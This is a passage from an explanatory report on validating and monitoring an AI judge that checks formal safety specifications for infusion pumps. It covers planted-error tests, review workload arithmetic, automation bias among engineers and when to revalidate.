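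Planted errors show which kinds of fault the judge misses. For the air requirement, the engineers could make these changes:

| Change to the specification | Effect | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Within half a second" becomes "at some later time" | The pump may stop after the air has reached the patient | Reject |
| "Off from *u* until a nurse next restarts the pump" becomes "off at *u*" | The pump may stop for an instant and start again by itself | Reject |
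| The rule applies only while the alarm is switched on | A pump with a muted alarm need not stop | Reject |
| An added assumption says the sensor never reads above 0.05 millilitres | The rule never applies, so every pump satisfies it | Reject |
| "0.1 millilitres" becomes "100 microlitres" | None | Accept |

The manufacturer reports results for planted errors separately from results for the AI system's own errors, because Mei and Douglas's judge caught planted errors more easily.

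The judge should answer a separate question about each possible fault. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* that judges become more lenient when they check many rules at once. In one example, a chatbot encourages a user to give a 10-year-old melatonin for sleep. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged this answer as a violation when it checked only the rule against regulated advice, but not when it checked a long rulebook that included the same rule. For every model tested, the inconsistency grew with the number of rules. Clearer rules and further training helped, but asking for structured reasoning did not reliably help.

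Separate questions also create more chances for a false rejection. If a specification must pass ten questions, each with an independent 1% chance of wrongly failing a correct one, the judge will reject about 10% of correct specifications (1 − 0.99¹⁰). The engineers should therefore ask only about faults that matter, and measure the error rates of the whole procedure.

Ordinary software then tests each specification on logs of simulated pumps. In one log, the sensor detects a bubble, and the motor stops after 0.3 seconds and stays off. The air specification must accept this log. It must reject a log in which the motor takes two seconds to stop and one in which the motor restarts by itself. These logs would also reveal the specification whose rule never applies, because that specification would accept the slow pump. The software also searches for contradictory assumptions. If the software proves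 that a specification is faulty, the judge cannot overrule that result.

The escalation rule has to be simple enough to leave no room for later dispute. The judge assesses each specification twice. If both verdicts are readable acceptances and the mechanical checks find nothing, the specification counts as accepted. Anything else counts as a rejection and goes to an engineer, including cases where the judge calls the requirement ambiguous. The plan could also escalate cases where the judge reports low confidence, as FINOS recommends, but only after the background run has shown that the judge makes more errors in those cases.

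For every verdict, the manufacturer records the requirement, the specification, the judge's full output, the model version and provider, the prompt, the results of the mechanical checks, and the name and decision of any human reviewer. If someone later finds that the judge misses a certain kind of fault, the manufacturer can use these records to identify the other specifications that the same version accepted.

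### Counting the reviews

Suppose the next batch also contains 1,000 specifications, 250 of them faulty. The judge, with its checks, falsely accepts 4% of the faulty ones and falsely rejects 8% of the correct ones. It then accepts 690 correct and 10 faulty specifications, or 700 in total, and rejects 240 faulty and 60 correct ones. Reviewing every rejection and a random tenth of the acceptances takes

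> 300 + 70 = 370 reviews

instead of 1,000. At half an hour each, the engineers would spend 185 hours on them instead of 500.

On average, the random tenth contains only one of the 10 faulty specifications that the judge accepted, and in about a third of such batches it contains none. Reviewing the sample gives an estimate of how often the judge's acceptances are wrong, but most of the faulty specifications still get through.

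This is one reason for keeping the critical class with people. If the judge is equally accurate in all three classes, it accepts 70 critical specifications, one of them faulty. Having engineers read all 70 instead of a tenth adds 63 reviews:

| Specifications | Number | Share reviewed | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 300 | All | 300 |
| Accepted, critical | 70 | All | 70 |
| Accepted, serious or minor | 630 | A random tenth | 63 |
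| **Total** | **1,000** | | **433** |

The extra work is modest compared with the evidence the manufacturer would otherwise need. To show that the judge accepts fewer than 1 in 1,000 faulty critical specifications, the manufacturer would have to test it on about 3,000 of them, or 120 batches of 25, and the judge would have to reject every one.

Engineers make mistakes too, and may well miss more critical faults than the judge does. That would be a good reason to keep the judge as a second reader. Suppose an engineer misses 10% of these faults and the judge misses 4%. If their errors were independent, only 0.4% would escape both. Shared errors would raise that figure, but the two together would still probably miss fewer faults than the judge alone.

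The judge also doesn't save work right away. In the background run, a second engineer had to read all 1,000 specifications, and a third had to settle the disagreements. Each later batch saves 567 reviews, so the manufacturer needs about two more batches to make up for the extra work. If it has to repeat the background run every year but has only one batch a year, the judge will never reduce the total work.

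MedJUDGE's suggested 15% limit on overrides needs some care here. In 370 reviews, accurate engineers would overrule 60 rejections and about one acceptance, or 16.5% of the verdicts. That would trigger a formal review, although nearly all the overruled verdicts were false alarms. If false alarms fell to 30 and the engineers found four faulty specifications among the 70 sampled acceptances, the override rate would drop to 9% and no longer trigger a review, even though about four times as many faulty specifications would be getting through.

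The manufacturer should therefore set a limit for each kind of override. At the judge's measured rates, the engineers would normally find about one fault among the sampled acceptances. If they find four or more, the plan requires the manufacturer to suspend the judge and have people read all the remaining acceptances.

### How reviewers come to over-trust a judge

All these numbers depend on the engineers reading each specification as carefully as they did before they had the judge. People who supervise a reliable machine tend to accept its suggestions without checking them, which psychologists call automation bias. NASA lists it among the problems human oversight must address, and FINOS warns that organisations may cut back necessary oversight because they rely too much on a judge.

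This could happen to the pump engineers. About one of the 70 sampled acceptances is faulty, so an engineer who approved all of them without reading would be right about 69 times. One who agreed with every rejection would be right 80% of the time. Either habit would save hours of work, and nobody would notice it from day to day.

The judge's written explanation can make matters worse. An engineer who reads in it that the half-second limit is present may find the limit and stop checking, without noticing that the pump is allowed to restart by itself.

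NASA recommends measuring how often people override an AI system and how long they spend on each task. A sudden fall in reading time from half an hour to five minutes would be a warning sign. A low override rate is harder to interpret, because it could mean the judge is excellent or that nobody is checking it.

The manufacturer can test its engineers with planted errors as well, to learn whether they agree with the judge because it is right or because they miss its mistakes. It could mix 20 specifications with known faults into the 433 reviews, which adds less than 5% to the work. If the engineers find all 20 faults and overrule none of the judge's other acceptances, the judge is probably doing well. If they miss 8 of the 20, their approval is weak evidence that the judge is right. The engineers should know that the test exists but not which specifications are planted, and the software must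 remove those specifications before anyone uses them to build a pump.

The review software can also hide the judge's verdict until the engineer has recorded an independent one. It should show accepted and rejected specifications in random order so that the engineer cannot guess the verdict from their order. Blind review takes longer than confirming the judge's explanation, so a manufacturer that wants the full saving will be tempted to drop it. But reviews by engineers who have seen the verdict cannot serve as independent reference labels.

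### When to validate again

If the judge, its task or the material it assesses changes, the manufacturer has to repeat some or all of the validation:

| Change | Example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model or provider | The provider replaces the model with a newer version | The full test on stored labels and planted errors |
| Prompt or criteria | Engineers add a question about blocked lines | The same test, with new planted errors for the added question |
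| Domain | The company starts to make dialysis machines | Hazard classes, expert labels and planted errors |
| System that writes the specifications | A stronger model takes over the translation | Expert labels on the new system's specifications |
| No known change | Three months have passed | A fixed set of test cases |

A change of model or prompt takes fairly little work to test, because the manufacturer can reuse its existing labels. It should hold some of them back so that nobody adjusts the prompt to suit the whole set. The manufacturer should run the full test even after a small change to the criteria. RAND's experiments showed how much the prompt can matter, and Liao and colleagues' results suggest that adding a rule can make a judge more lenient about the existing rules.

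Revalidating a judge for a new domain takes more work because the old labels no longer apply. RAND regards disagreement with experts as a particular problem for judges in specialised scientific and safety-critical fields. A judge that is accurate about air bubbles in a pump may be much less accurate about the membranes in a dialysis machine.

A provider may change how it runs a model without the company using it knowing, for example by storing the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that this can affect the model's behaviour in ways that are hard to see from overall scores. MedJUDGE therefore recommends fixing the model version and routinely running a set of cases with known answers, with an alert if the results move more than 5% from the baseline. It also suggests recalibrating the judge periodically,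 such as every quarter.

A fixed set of cases cannot detect a change in the specifications that reach the judge. A new translation model might make subtler mistakes that the stored cases do not include, and the judge's score on those cases could stay the same. Only fresh human labels would reveal these mistakes, which is another use for the random tenth of acceptances.

A stronger translation model may be the easiest change to overlook because it looks like an improvement. If the new model got only 5% of the specifications wrong and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the judge would accept 2 faulty specifications instead of 10. Reviewing all the rejections and a tenth of the acceptances would take about 212 reviews instead of 370, but 76 of the 124 rejections would be false alarms. The judge's error rates may also change, as GPT-5.2's mistaken rejections of newer models' translations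 suggest. Until people have labelled enough of the new model's work, the manufacturer cannot know how many faulty specifications the judge is accepting.
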